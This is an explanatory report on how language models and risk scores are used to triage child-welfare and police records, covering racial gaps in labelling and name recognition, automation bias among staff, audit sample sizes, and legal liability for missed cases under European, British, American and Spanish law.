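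The researchers then measured how much more likely each word was to appear in notes about one group than in all the other notes. "Belt", "bus", "shelter" and "housing" were typical of notes about Black families, while "heroin", "methadone", "anxiety" and "therapist" were typical of notes about white families. Much of this probably reflects real differences in why families came to the agency's attention.

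Some differences were more about style. For each word typical of notes about one group, Field and colleagues looked for words that staff used in similar contexts but that weren't typical of that group. Staff wrote "whooped" in notes about Black families where they wrote "spanked" in others, and "informed" where they otherwise wrote "stated". This is partly because staff quote the people they interview, with or without quotation marks, so notes about Black families often contain African American English.

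Such small differences can affect a label. If an agency searched its notes for physical punishment using a list that included "spanked" but not "whooped", it would miss more Black children than white children, even if neither the list nor the notes mentioned race. A language model would probably know both words, but it might not treat them as equally serious. In the same county, adding words from notes to a risk model barely changed the overall racial gap, but it widened the gap in false alarms among children who had notes.

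### Software that misses names

Field and colleagues found a clearer racial gap in software that does something apparently harmless, which is to pick out people's names. Agencies want such software because their official lists of a child's relatives are often out of date. The researchers took clients' names from the county's records, located them in the notes and checked how many of these mentions four widely available systems recognised as names. The table gives their recall for full names in case notes:

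| System | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| NLTK | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Flair, trained on the OntoNotes dataset | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Flair, trained on the CoNLL dataset | 97.2% | 98.9% |

Every system found a smaller share of Black clients' names than of white clients' names. This was true of full names and first names, in both referrals and case notes. The gap was widest for first names in case notes, where spaCy found 61% of Black clients' names and 73% of white clients'. The best system had a gap of only 1.7 points, but it missed Black clients' names two and a half times as often (2.8% against 1.1%). Across about 858,000 mentions of Black clients, that gap amounts to about 14,500 additional missed names. The systems tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious" or "Ruby".

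If the software misses a relative's name, a child could lose the chance of a home with family. Suppose a court orders a child's removal on a Friday evening, and the caseworker runs the software over several hundred notes to find family members who might help. One note mentions weekends with an aunt called Precious. If the software treats "Precious" as an adjective, it will leave the aunt off the list, nobody will ring her, and the child may spend the night with strangers or in a group home. Several mentions of the aunt may not help, because the software could make the same mistake each time.

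Nobody has measured how often this happens. The test used people already on the county's lists, whereas a caseworker would be looking for relatives who are not on them. Current language models would probably recognise most of these names, but an agency can easily check that with its own client list.

Field and colleagues also tested coreference systems, which link different mentions of the same person, such as "Ms Carter", "she" and "BM" (for birth mother). A note about drug use means something different if the user is the child. After training on the county's notes, one system found slightly more of the problems mentioned in notes about Black families than in those about white families (83.6% against 81.6%), and slightly fewer of the treatments and services (83.9% against 86.1%). If real, these differences could make Black families look worse and white families look better supported. But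 the test had only 49 notes about Black families and 31 about white families, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences in overall performance.

### What an agency would have to measure

To compare miss rates, an agency needs to identify true cases in each group, including ones the model didn't flag. Reviewers can do this by reading a random sample of each group's records without seeing the model's flags. The agency can use the same samples to estimate precision and the share of records flagged. It should repeat the comparison after staff have acted on the flags, since their decisions can narrow or widen a gap between groups.

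The number of true cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] ÷ (m₁ − m₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200.

Reviewers have to read many more records than that to find 200 true cases. This table uses the corrected base rates from the UK police logs, 22.9% for mental ill health and 2.9% for homelessness:

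| Miss rates to tell apart | True cases per group | Logs per group, mental ill health | Logs per group, homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 870 | 6,900 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 3,000 | 23,400 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 16,800 | 132,000 |

A force could detect a large gap for mental ill health with a few weeks of reading, but detecting one for homelessness is much harder. The area that supplied the UK logs produced about 1,000 a month. If a minority group accounted for 5% of them, it would take more than 11 years to collect 6,900 logs about that group. The force could pool logs from all its areas or work with other forces. It could also read more logs about the majority. Once it knows the majority's miss rate precisely, about 125 true cases from the smaller group are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%.

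The comparison also depends on who records ethnicity and who does the reviewing. In the American county, staff entered people's race, and it was unknown for 11% of the people on referrals. Reviewers can also misread dialect. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive if they knew the likely dialect. Reviewers who know how local people talk would therefore make better reference labels.

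Comparing matched versions of the same record takes less work, because it requires far fewer records and no reference labels. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) has a design that an agency could copy. It pairs each scenario containing a clue to race, gender or religion with a control version without one, and runs every version 30 times on each of eleven models, which helps to separate real effects from random variation. An agency could also vary the dialect or the neighbourhood. The comparison would show how the model handles a record, but not whether staff had written it fairly.

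An agency should publish the number of true cases beside each miss rate. If a model missed none of 12 homeless people from one group, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 22%.

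## How workers use a flag or a score

A label affects people only through a worker's decision to act on it or leave the record alone. Workers can correct a model's mistakes, repeat them, or stop trusting its labels, so an agency's error rate may be lower or higher than its model's.

### Wrong flags and missing flags

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite other evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error. A worker who acts on a wrong flag makes a commission error, such as sending an outreach team to a man whose log clearly shows he is staying at a hotel. A worker who overlooks a case because no flag appeared makes an omission error. The standard example is a pilot who relies on automatic warnings instead of checking for problems.

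The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, ignoring a tool's good advice after seeing it go wrong. In earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people relied on a tool less after it repeated a mistake. A model that flags every hotel stay as homelessness could easily have this effect, and the outreach team might then ignore the flag for a man asleep in a doorway.

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with checkable answers, such as diagnosing an illness, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Finding a stated need in a log is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting, so staff may trust a language model's labels more readily than risk scores. However, the pattern could just reflect which tasks researchers chose to study.

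Omission errors are the hardest to see in triage, because nobody visits the person whose record stayed closed. Workers also rarely get feedback. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that hotline staff in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations.

In the earlier control-room example, staff found 30 of the 50 true cases without a model. The table gives the total they would find with one, if they caught every true case it flagged plus some of the others:

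| Model's recall | Staff search unflagged records as carefully as before | Staff find a third as many in unflagged records | Staff stop searching unflagged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 46 | 45 |
| 60% | 42 | 34 | 30 |
| 40% | 38 | 26 | 20 |

At 90% recall, careless staff lose little. At 40% recall, the same flags help careful staff find eight more people than they would alone, but cause careless staff to find up to ten fewer. The number of flags and their precision are the same across each row, so a manager who monitored only those figures would not see this difference.

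### When a fault showed staff the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues check for both kinds of error in real decisions. After the county introduced its 1-to-20 screening score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later obtained the scores staff should have seen.

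The study covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation. A score of 18 or more for the risk of removal made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score made investigation mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
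| Correct score made investigation mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, other referrals | About 30% |

Staff responded to the tool by investigating more of the high-scoring referrals, though the share they investigated overall stayed at about 45%. They also seem to have noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among referrals whose correct score was high enough to make investigation mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals they investigated in the 11–15 range, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

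This is good evidence against widespread omission errors, but some of the "correct" scores used information that changed as a case developed, such as who the suspected abuser was. An investigation could turn up such information and raise the recalculated score, making it look as if staff had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

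The evidence on commission errors is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of the referrals that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory, but nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without the mark. Outside the top range of scores, staff showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

It probably helped that staff heard the allegation themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's own system, where the correct information was still visible. It probably also helped that they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A control-room worker who sees only a model's label and a one-line summary would have much less to check the label against.

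### How staff decisions changed racial gaps

Staff can also disagree with a tool more often for one group than for another. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 points in the actual decisions.

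The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, cut-off of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

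The main finding held, but the first two rows are almost the same. Staff kept the tool's larger gap from affecting families, and their own gap stayed roughly where it had started. The cut-off slightly exaggerates the contrast between the tool and staff, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children and staff investigated about 47%. At the much stricter cut-off for mandatory investigation, the tool's gap would have been 11.7 points, still wider than the staff's.

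A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since the groups could differ in how many children are in danger. Cheng and colleagues also tried to compare the accuracy of the tool and the staff, counting an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon referred again. The tool was more accurate in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%), but the staff were more accurate in the new data (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate.

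Interviews with 13 hotline staff suggest that they departed from the score because they looked at the whole referral and discounted facts they thought the tool weighted too heavily. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a case in which a worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

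Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody proposed to run the tool without staff, so they compare staff decisions before and after its introduction. In 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, staff had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool arrived, mainly among the highest-risk referrals, where investigation was the default. Vaithianathan led the tool's development, and she and Putnam-Hornstein run a research programme on such tools, so independent confirmation would be valuable. But both comparisons found that the tool did not widen the gap when staff used it. That result matters most to an agency deciding whether to give staff a score, while Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical policy is more relevant to an agency considering letting the score decide.

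Judges have used risk scores unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where racial gaps grew after a risk tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human error made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences but discount those that were too harsh. This is selective acceptance, in which people follow advice when it suits what they already believe or prefer. To detect it, an agency has to count overrides separately for each group and in each direction, because the overall rate of agreement with the tool won't show it.

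### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny's results come from comparing periods or treating an accident as a natural experiment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) instead reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. They could look up a removal-risk score like Allegheny's for a random half of households, but their screen showed no score for the rest.

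The team always heard the account of the call first. Nobody had to look at the score or follow it, but teams wrote it in their notes for at least 73% of the referrals where it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated about the same share of both groups. A combined index of six hospital measures also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Its main strength is that hospitals, rather than the agency whose decisions were being tested, recorded the outcomes.

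The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they talked about, with more attention to who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier referrals. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, teams did not have to piece together the family's history and so had more time for the current allegation. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing them to investigate every high-scoring child would have produced worse results.

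A language model may be harder to use in this way. The Colorado score summarised past records and took no account of the new allegation, so the team could combine it with their own reading of the allegation. A model adds very little when it labels the same 80-word report that the worker is about to read. It is more useful when the file contains hundreds of notes, but then the worker is less able to notice what it left out.

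### Spanish officers who rarely changed a rating

Spanish police officers can raise the risk level that VioGén automatically assigns to a victim of partner violence. A 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, but may be repeating the 2014 result. In Allegheny, by contrast, supervisors closed between a fifth and a third of the referrals marked as mandatory, depending on the dataset.

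The difference may be partly due to how much work an override creates. In Allegheny, overriding a mandatory mark saves workers an investigation, while in Spain, raising a rating commits the police to more protection. According to a summary of the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised ratings even less often when they felt overworked, though the audit's sample was not representative.

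An unchanged rating can affect later decisions by people who know less about the case. In February 2018, Itziar P. reported threats from her husband, whom she had recorded saying, "We will all end up dead and me in jail". An officer entered her answers, and the report rated the risk as low. Relying partly on that rating, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing the couple's two daughters. Their father killed them seven months later.

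The 95% figure alone doesn't establish automation bias, because most automatic ratings may have been reasonable. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that new attacks were rare among women with low ratings, although the published data are too thin for a full outside evaluation. Suppose the software rates 1,000 women and puts 60 of them too low, and officers raise 50 ratings:

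| | Officers recognise the errors | Officers choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings left unchanged | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Low ratings corrected | 45 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Raised without need | 5 | 47 |

Either group of officers would leave 95% of ratings unchanged. To tell the groups apart, researchers would need to know which ratings were wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny.

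The figure also dates from 2014. Spain replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024 and introduced a new protocol on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. Officers may now change ratings more or less often.

### Whether quoted evidence helps

A language model can quote the passage that supports a flag, whereas a score from 1 to 20 comes with no such evidence. In seconds, a worker can judge a mental health flag from the quotation "stopped taking his olanzapine", or dismiss a homelessness flag that rests on "staying at the Station Hotel". Quotations should therefore reduce commission errors, in which a worker accepts a wrong flag, at least for needs that a record states in plain words.

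Quotations from the record don't help workers catch risks the model missed, because the model can't quote a passage it didn't identify. They could even make workers more likely to miss those risks. If the model quotes a remark about drinking, a busy worker may read the quotation, deal with the drinking and never reach the line about a violent partner.

De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Allegheny's tool, which gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed the facts it was using, staff might have noticed the false zeros, but they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original data. They cite one study in which explanations of Facebook's news feed helped people understand how it worked but not judge whether its output was right, and another in which explanations misled people.

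Experiments with scores can't show how professionals respond to a language model's written advice. A fluent paragraph may persuade a worker more than a number does, or an obvious mistake in it may put the worker on guard. Tests of models alone can't show this either. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, for example, measured how well a model labelled notes, not what caseworkers would have done with the labels. A useful trial would give professionals the same records with no label, a right label or a wrong one, and vary whether a quotation came with the label. It would also need records where a need was present but not flagged, to test omissions as well as wrong flags.

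Staff who write the records can also influence the labels. *The Promises and Perils* cites fieldwork in which caseworkers who knew a tool's weaknesses changed what they entered to correct its output. With a model that reads text, an officer could add a phrase that reliably triggers a flag, or leave one out to avoid the work a flag would create. Adding the phrase might help a person the model would otherwise miss, but it would also make the record a less honest account.

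### Remedies in the review process

Allegheny's call screeners assessed each referral and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, but the supervisor, who made the final decision, saw the score from the start. In Colorado, the team heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score. Staff in both places used some independent judgement when working with scores, but neither county tested whether hearing the case before seeing the score contributed to this.

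Requiring staff to read every record before seeing its label cancels the time the labels save. An agency could instead require this for only a sample. Suppose workers judge 200 records, then see the labels and change 15 answers. If a later check finds that 11 changes corrected an error and 4 introduced one, the labels are helping overall, and the 4 new errors are worth discussing with staff. Reading without labels would also give newer workers practice that Allegheny's original staff already had.

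**Random checks of unflagged records** are the most direct way to find cases the model missed. Researchers have used such samples to test models, as Relins and Birks did with the UK logs, but those tests measure how accurate the labels are, not how regular checks affect staff. In the control-room example from earlier, 5 of 860 unflagged records were true cases. A reviewer who read ten of those records each working day would find a missed case about once every three and a half weeks, and may well begin to skim after two weeks of finding nothing.

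An agency can guard against skimming by planting invented records with known answers. Some should describe a clear need but carry no flag, and others should carry a flag that the text contradicts. Airport security does something similar when it puts images of fake weapons on baggage screens. The Allegheny fault was an accidental test of this kind, and it showed that such errors can reveal how closely staff read. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing wrong scores for real families would be unethical. Invented records avoid this problem, provided that someone withdraws them before police or social workers are sent out.

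Planted omissions would measure a team's detection rate more precisely than one worker's. If a worker catches 12 of 20, their true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Managers who punished individuals for such results would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would encourage staff to look for planted omissions instead of people in need.

A tool could show staff when repeated runs of a model disagree, for example by reporting that three runs out of five found strong evidence. In the Boston study, labels that varied between runs matched human labels less often, which suggests that disagreement can help identify less reliable labels. The study didn't test how workers would respond to this information, and they might ignore it. In Colorado, the screen showed the chance of removal alongside the score (14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20), yet the teams seem to have discussed only the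 score. Showing that all five runs found no evidence could also make staff less willing to open the record, even when all five were wrong.

**Workload limits.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure and on complex tasks, and the Spanish interviews suggest the same. Neither source tested a limit on cases per worker, but planners can still calculate how much time reviews need. If 140 flags arrive in a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes nearly 12 hours. One person on a seven-hour shift would have three minutes for each.

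A limit of 84 flags would restore the five minutes but leave 56 flags unread. At the precision in the earlier example, about 18 of the unread flags would be true cases. A limit therefore protects people only if the agency also decides who will read the remaining flags and how soon.

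## Who answers when a case is missed

If nobody reads a record and someone is later hurt, a court, coroner or regulator will want to know why the record went unread. Courts have rarely dealt with software that sorts written records, so this section starts with an invented case.

### An unread log

A woman rings the police on 101 about the couple next door. She tells the operator that the man has been shouting at night and that she hasn't seen his partner since Friday. She adds that the partner once told her he had grabbed her by the throat. The operator types this log:

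> Caller reports ongoing noise from No. 16, male shouting at night. Has not seen female occupant since Friday. Quiet at time of call. Advised to contact council noise team.

The force uses a language model to look for signs of domestic abuse in non-emergency logs. The model is run five times on this log, and it returns "no evidence" three times, "weak evidence" once and "strong evidence" once. Under the voting rule that Relins and Birks used, the result is "no evidence". The force closes logs with that label without anyone reading them, and nine days later the man kills his partner.

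| Who | Choice | Evidence that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Treated the call as a noise complaint and left out the remark about the throat | The call recording and the typed log |
| Vendor | Chose the model and wrote a prompt that looks mainly for explicit mentions of violence | The contract, and the prompt if anyone saved that version |
| Senior managers | Decided to close logs with three "none" votes and no more than one "strong" | Minutes of a meeting, or just a number in a settings file |
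| Supervisor | Stopped the weekly check of unflagged logs during a staff shortage | Rotas and emails |

If any of these people had chosen differently, someone might have read the log or rung the neighbour back. But the evidence against the operator is by far the easiest to find. If the force kept only the final label, an inquiry would see a computer that found nothing and an operator who left out the most important sentence, but would not see that one run had found strong evidence.

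### When police have to act on a risk

In Europe, the state's main duty to protect people from killers comes from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life. The leading case is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil and, after months of incidents that the police knew about, shot the boy and killed his father.

In Osman v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have avoided it. The Osmans lost on this point because the Court wasn't persuaded that the police should have recognised such a risk at any decisive stage.

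*Kurt v Austria* (2021) sets out what this means in domestic violence cases. A mother had accused her husband of rape, bodily harm and dangerous threats, and the police had barred him from the home. He took their son out of his classroom, with the teacher's permission, and murdered him, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria*. The judges found no breach of Article 2, by ten votes to seven according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Kurt v Austria*. The headnote to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kurt v. Austria* says this was because there was no discernible real and immediate risk that the father would murder the child.

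The mother lost her case, but the judgment added to the duties of the police. The European Court of Human Rights' *Domestic violence* (2025), a summary of the case law, explains that authorities must respond immediately to an allegation of domestic violence and assess whether anyone's life is at risk. The assessment must be "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". "Autonomous" means that the police can't rely only on the victim's own view of the danger. The judges accepted that standard checklists can help, and wanted the authorities to keep at least a basic record of how they assessed the risk.

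In the invented case, the force could hardly argue that it never received the warning, because the neighbour gave it to an operator. It is harder to say whether the police ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life. One second-hand remark about the throat may not be enough, but it is an allegation of domestic violence, so under *Kurt* the police should have looked into it. The model's "no evidence" would be a poor substitute for an assessment, because it was based on four short sentences that left out the allegation and involved no call back to the neighbour or check for earlier calls.

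The Court also asks specifically about danger to life, as the academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) points out. Most of the tools in earlier sections predict repeat assaults or find stated needs. A low score from one of these tools wouldn't show that the police had considered whether the man might kill.

A family doesn't have to prove that proper action would have saved the victim. In *N.D. v Switzerland* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights criticised an inadequate risk assessment, poor coordination between services, and a failure to take measures that would have had a real chance of changing events or reducing the harm.

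*Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) describes opinions in which Judge Pinto de Albuquerque argued that police who wait for an immediate risk will often arrive too late. He proposed requiring only a "present" risk. This standard would help the family in the invented case, but it would also oblige police to act on many more reports, most of which would never have led to a death.

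### Suing for a missed warning in Britain and America

A negligence claim is another route, but in England and Wales it usually fails. In August 2009, Joanna Michael rang 999 from her home in Cardiff and said that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. A phone mast had routed the call to neighbouring Gwent Police, whose operator graded it for an immediate response but left out the threat to kill when summarising the call for South Wales Police. South Wales Police chose a grade that allowed 60 minutes to respond. About a quarter of an hour after her first call, Michael rang again and screamed. When officers arrived, they found that her former partner had stabbed her to death.

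In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five to two that the police owed no duty of care in negligence to Joanna Michael, who was killed after calling 999. English law doesn't generally make a public body liable for failing to prevent harm by someone else, unless it took responsibility for the person's safety. The police hadn't done so here, because the operator had promised only to pass the call on, not to get officers there in time. The judges let the family's human rights claim go to trial. The Supreme Court has since taken a similar approach to councils' social services in *N v Poole* (2019) and *HXA v Surrey* (2023).

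No software was at fault in *Michael*, but a language model could also leave a threat to kill out of a summary. A police force that used a model to summarise calls before grading them would probably be in the same legal position. It would not owe damages in negligence, but it might have to answer a claim under Article 2.

In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), two victims of John Worboys sued the police under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment. Worboys, a London taxi driver, had drugged and assaulted many women over several years, and police mishandled the reports. The Supreme Court ruled that serious mistakes in a particular investigation can breach the police's duty to investigate, even if the force's general systems are sound. The two women kept their damages, about £41,000 in total. By analogy, a force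 could be liable if its software gave a rape report low priority and nobody investigated it, although an isolated minor mistake wouldn't be enough.

American constitutional law gives victims much less. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua. A caseworker visited and recorded suspicious injuries in her files, but left Joshua with his father. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court ruled by six to three that the Constitution doesn't generally require the state to protect people from private violence unless it has taken them into custody. A family may still have a claim under state law, depending on the state.

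### A flag that nobody acted on

Joshua's caseworker recorded the danger, so *DeShaney* is closer to a case in which a model flags a risk and nobody acts on it than to one in which the model misses the risk.

Suppose the model had flagged the neighbour's log, but the flag sat in a queue for nine days. The family would have better evidence that the force had a reason to look, but the flag wouldn't prove that anyone knew of a risk to life. In the earlier control-room example, only 45 of 140 flags were true cases, and few cases of domestic abuse end in a killing. The force could also argue that it had more flags than its staff could read, since *Osman* doesn't place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. It would then need to show that it had a sensible way of choosing which flags to read first.

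The main routes would treat the two versions of the case roughly as follows:

| Route | Log unflagged and unread | Log flagged and ignored | Software in the leading case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights claim (*Osman*, *Kurt*) | Possible, if police ought to have known of a risk to life | Stronger | No |
| Negligence in England (*Michael*) | Very likely fails | Very likely fails | No |
| US Constitution (*DeShaney*) | Very likely fails | Very likely fails | No |
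| Claim against the Spanish state | Possible | Stronger | Yes, VioGén |

An agency could have a bad reason to raise its threshold for flagging cases, because every flag it ignores is evidence against it, and it looks blameless if the case was never flagged. The words "ought to have known" partly remove that incentive, because a force can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out, at least if a lawyer can show that it set the threshold knowing it would miss people.

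### Two Spanish cases with low ratings

A Spanish ruling deals directly with a risk rating. In September 2016, a woman in the province of Seville reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. VioGén rated her risk as "unappreciated", the lowest level, and a judge refused her a protection order. Her husband killed her a month later.

Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, sets out what the police could have known about a woman's risk before her death. A doctor had recorded a bruise below her left eye and scratches on her neck. She had told the authorities that her husband forced her to have sex, and there had been an earlier complaint about threats with a knife. Five days after she went to the police, her husband walked into her interview at the council's equality office. Staff wrote that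 she turned pale, trembled and wet herself. The office was in touch with the Guardia Civil six days before her death, but nobody raised her risk rating.

The Council of State, which advises the Spanish government, had recommended rejecting the family's claim because the judge, not the police, had refused the order. On 30 September 2020, the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, disagreed. It accepted that the rating didn't bind the judge and that even stronger protection can't always prevent a murder. But the rating gave the judge specialist information and determined how much protection the police offered. The court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €20,000 to each of the woman's parents and €70,000 to each of her two children.

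Spanish law helped the family because people can claim for harm caused by a public service without proving that any official was negligent, though they must still show that the service contributed to the harm. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez add that nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the software had also made a mistake, because its formula was secret. That uncertainty did not affect the result, since the ministry was responsible for both the software and the officers.

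The contents of the file were in doubt. The court stated that the police had carried out the assessments the protocol required, but the dissenting opinion from the Council of State, which the court quoted at length and praised, reported no trace of the completed forms.

The second case is the killing of Itziar Prats's two daughters, described earlier. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez report that the Council of State found in 2021 that the state was liable for a chain of errors by police, courts and the tool, including the use of an outdated version of VioGén. The finding was an official opinion, not a court ruling, and it led to compensation. It shows why an agency should record which version of its software produced each rating.

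As of 2023, García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez knew of no other Spanish ruling like the one from 2020. In 2018, the Tribunal Supremo awarded €600,000 to Ángela González Carreño, whose former partner killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit (*Sentencia nº 1263/2018*). The killing predated VioGén, so the ruling would apply to a faulty rating only by analogy.

### Putting a price on a lost chance

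Families often can't prove that a correct rating would have prevented an attack. *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* (Molina Sánchez, 2026) proposes paying them for the victim's lost chance of protection. If a victim had a 40% chance of being saved, her family would receive 40% of full compensation.

Molina Sánchez estimates that chance from a 2019 study of VioGén, in which 13.6% of women with police protection and 38.7% of women without it suffered another assault. The second rate is about 2.85 times the first. Among high-risk women with protection, 22.4% suffered another assault. Multiplying that rate by 2.85 gives an estimate of 63.8% for high-risk women without protection. The difference is 41.4 percentage points, so under Molina Sánchez's method a high-risk woman whom police wrongly left unprotected would receive 41.4% of full compensation.

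This calculation uses the wrong group. The 41.4% is the share of *all* unprotected high-risk women whom protection would have saved, including those whom nobody attacked. Only women who were attacked will claim. Of 100 unprotected women, about 64 would be attacked, and protection would have prevented about 41 of those attacks:

(63.8 − 22.4) ÷ 63.8 = 65%

The corrected share is the same at every risk level because Molina Sánchez multiplied every rate by 2.85. Using this share would raise the payment on a full claim of €100,000 from about €41,000 to €65,000. It would also mean that protection would more likely than not have prevented the attack, which is enough for full compensation under some legal standards.

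Both figures assume that protection caused the whole difference between the groups. The unprotected sample was small, and the women in it may have differed in other ways. The Manchester research described earlier suggests a far smaller benefit. If 15.6% of protected high-risk victims there suffered repeat violence, and 16.3% would have without protection, the lost chance would be only 0.7 ÷ 16.3, or about 4%. Repeat assaults are also a poor guide to killings, which are much rarer.

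Molina Sánchez's other proposal, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that the state should have to produce its records of what officers did and justify the risk rating. Victims in Spain usually see only their risk level, while the state holds those records and the assessment. In the invented case, the family would be even worse off without such a rule, because they might not know the log existed.

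### What the EU AI Act will require

The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, include police systems that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which describes VioGén. They also include systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help.

Other kinds of triage are harder to place. A model that sorts non-emergency reports for a police force may count as assessing potential victims, but one that ranks referrals for a council's child protection team doesn't clearly match any item on the list. Narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they involve profiling, which includes using software to evaluate a person's health or behaviour. A supplier might argue that finding mentions of homelessness is exempt, but a label on a named person could easily fall outside the exemption.

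For high-risk systems, the supplier must manage risks, document the system's accuracy and build it to log events automatically. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

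If a model screens out a log, reviewers never see its label and cannot override it. Effective oversight would therefore have to include regular checks of unflagged logs, though a person would not have to read every record.

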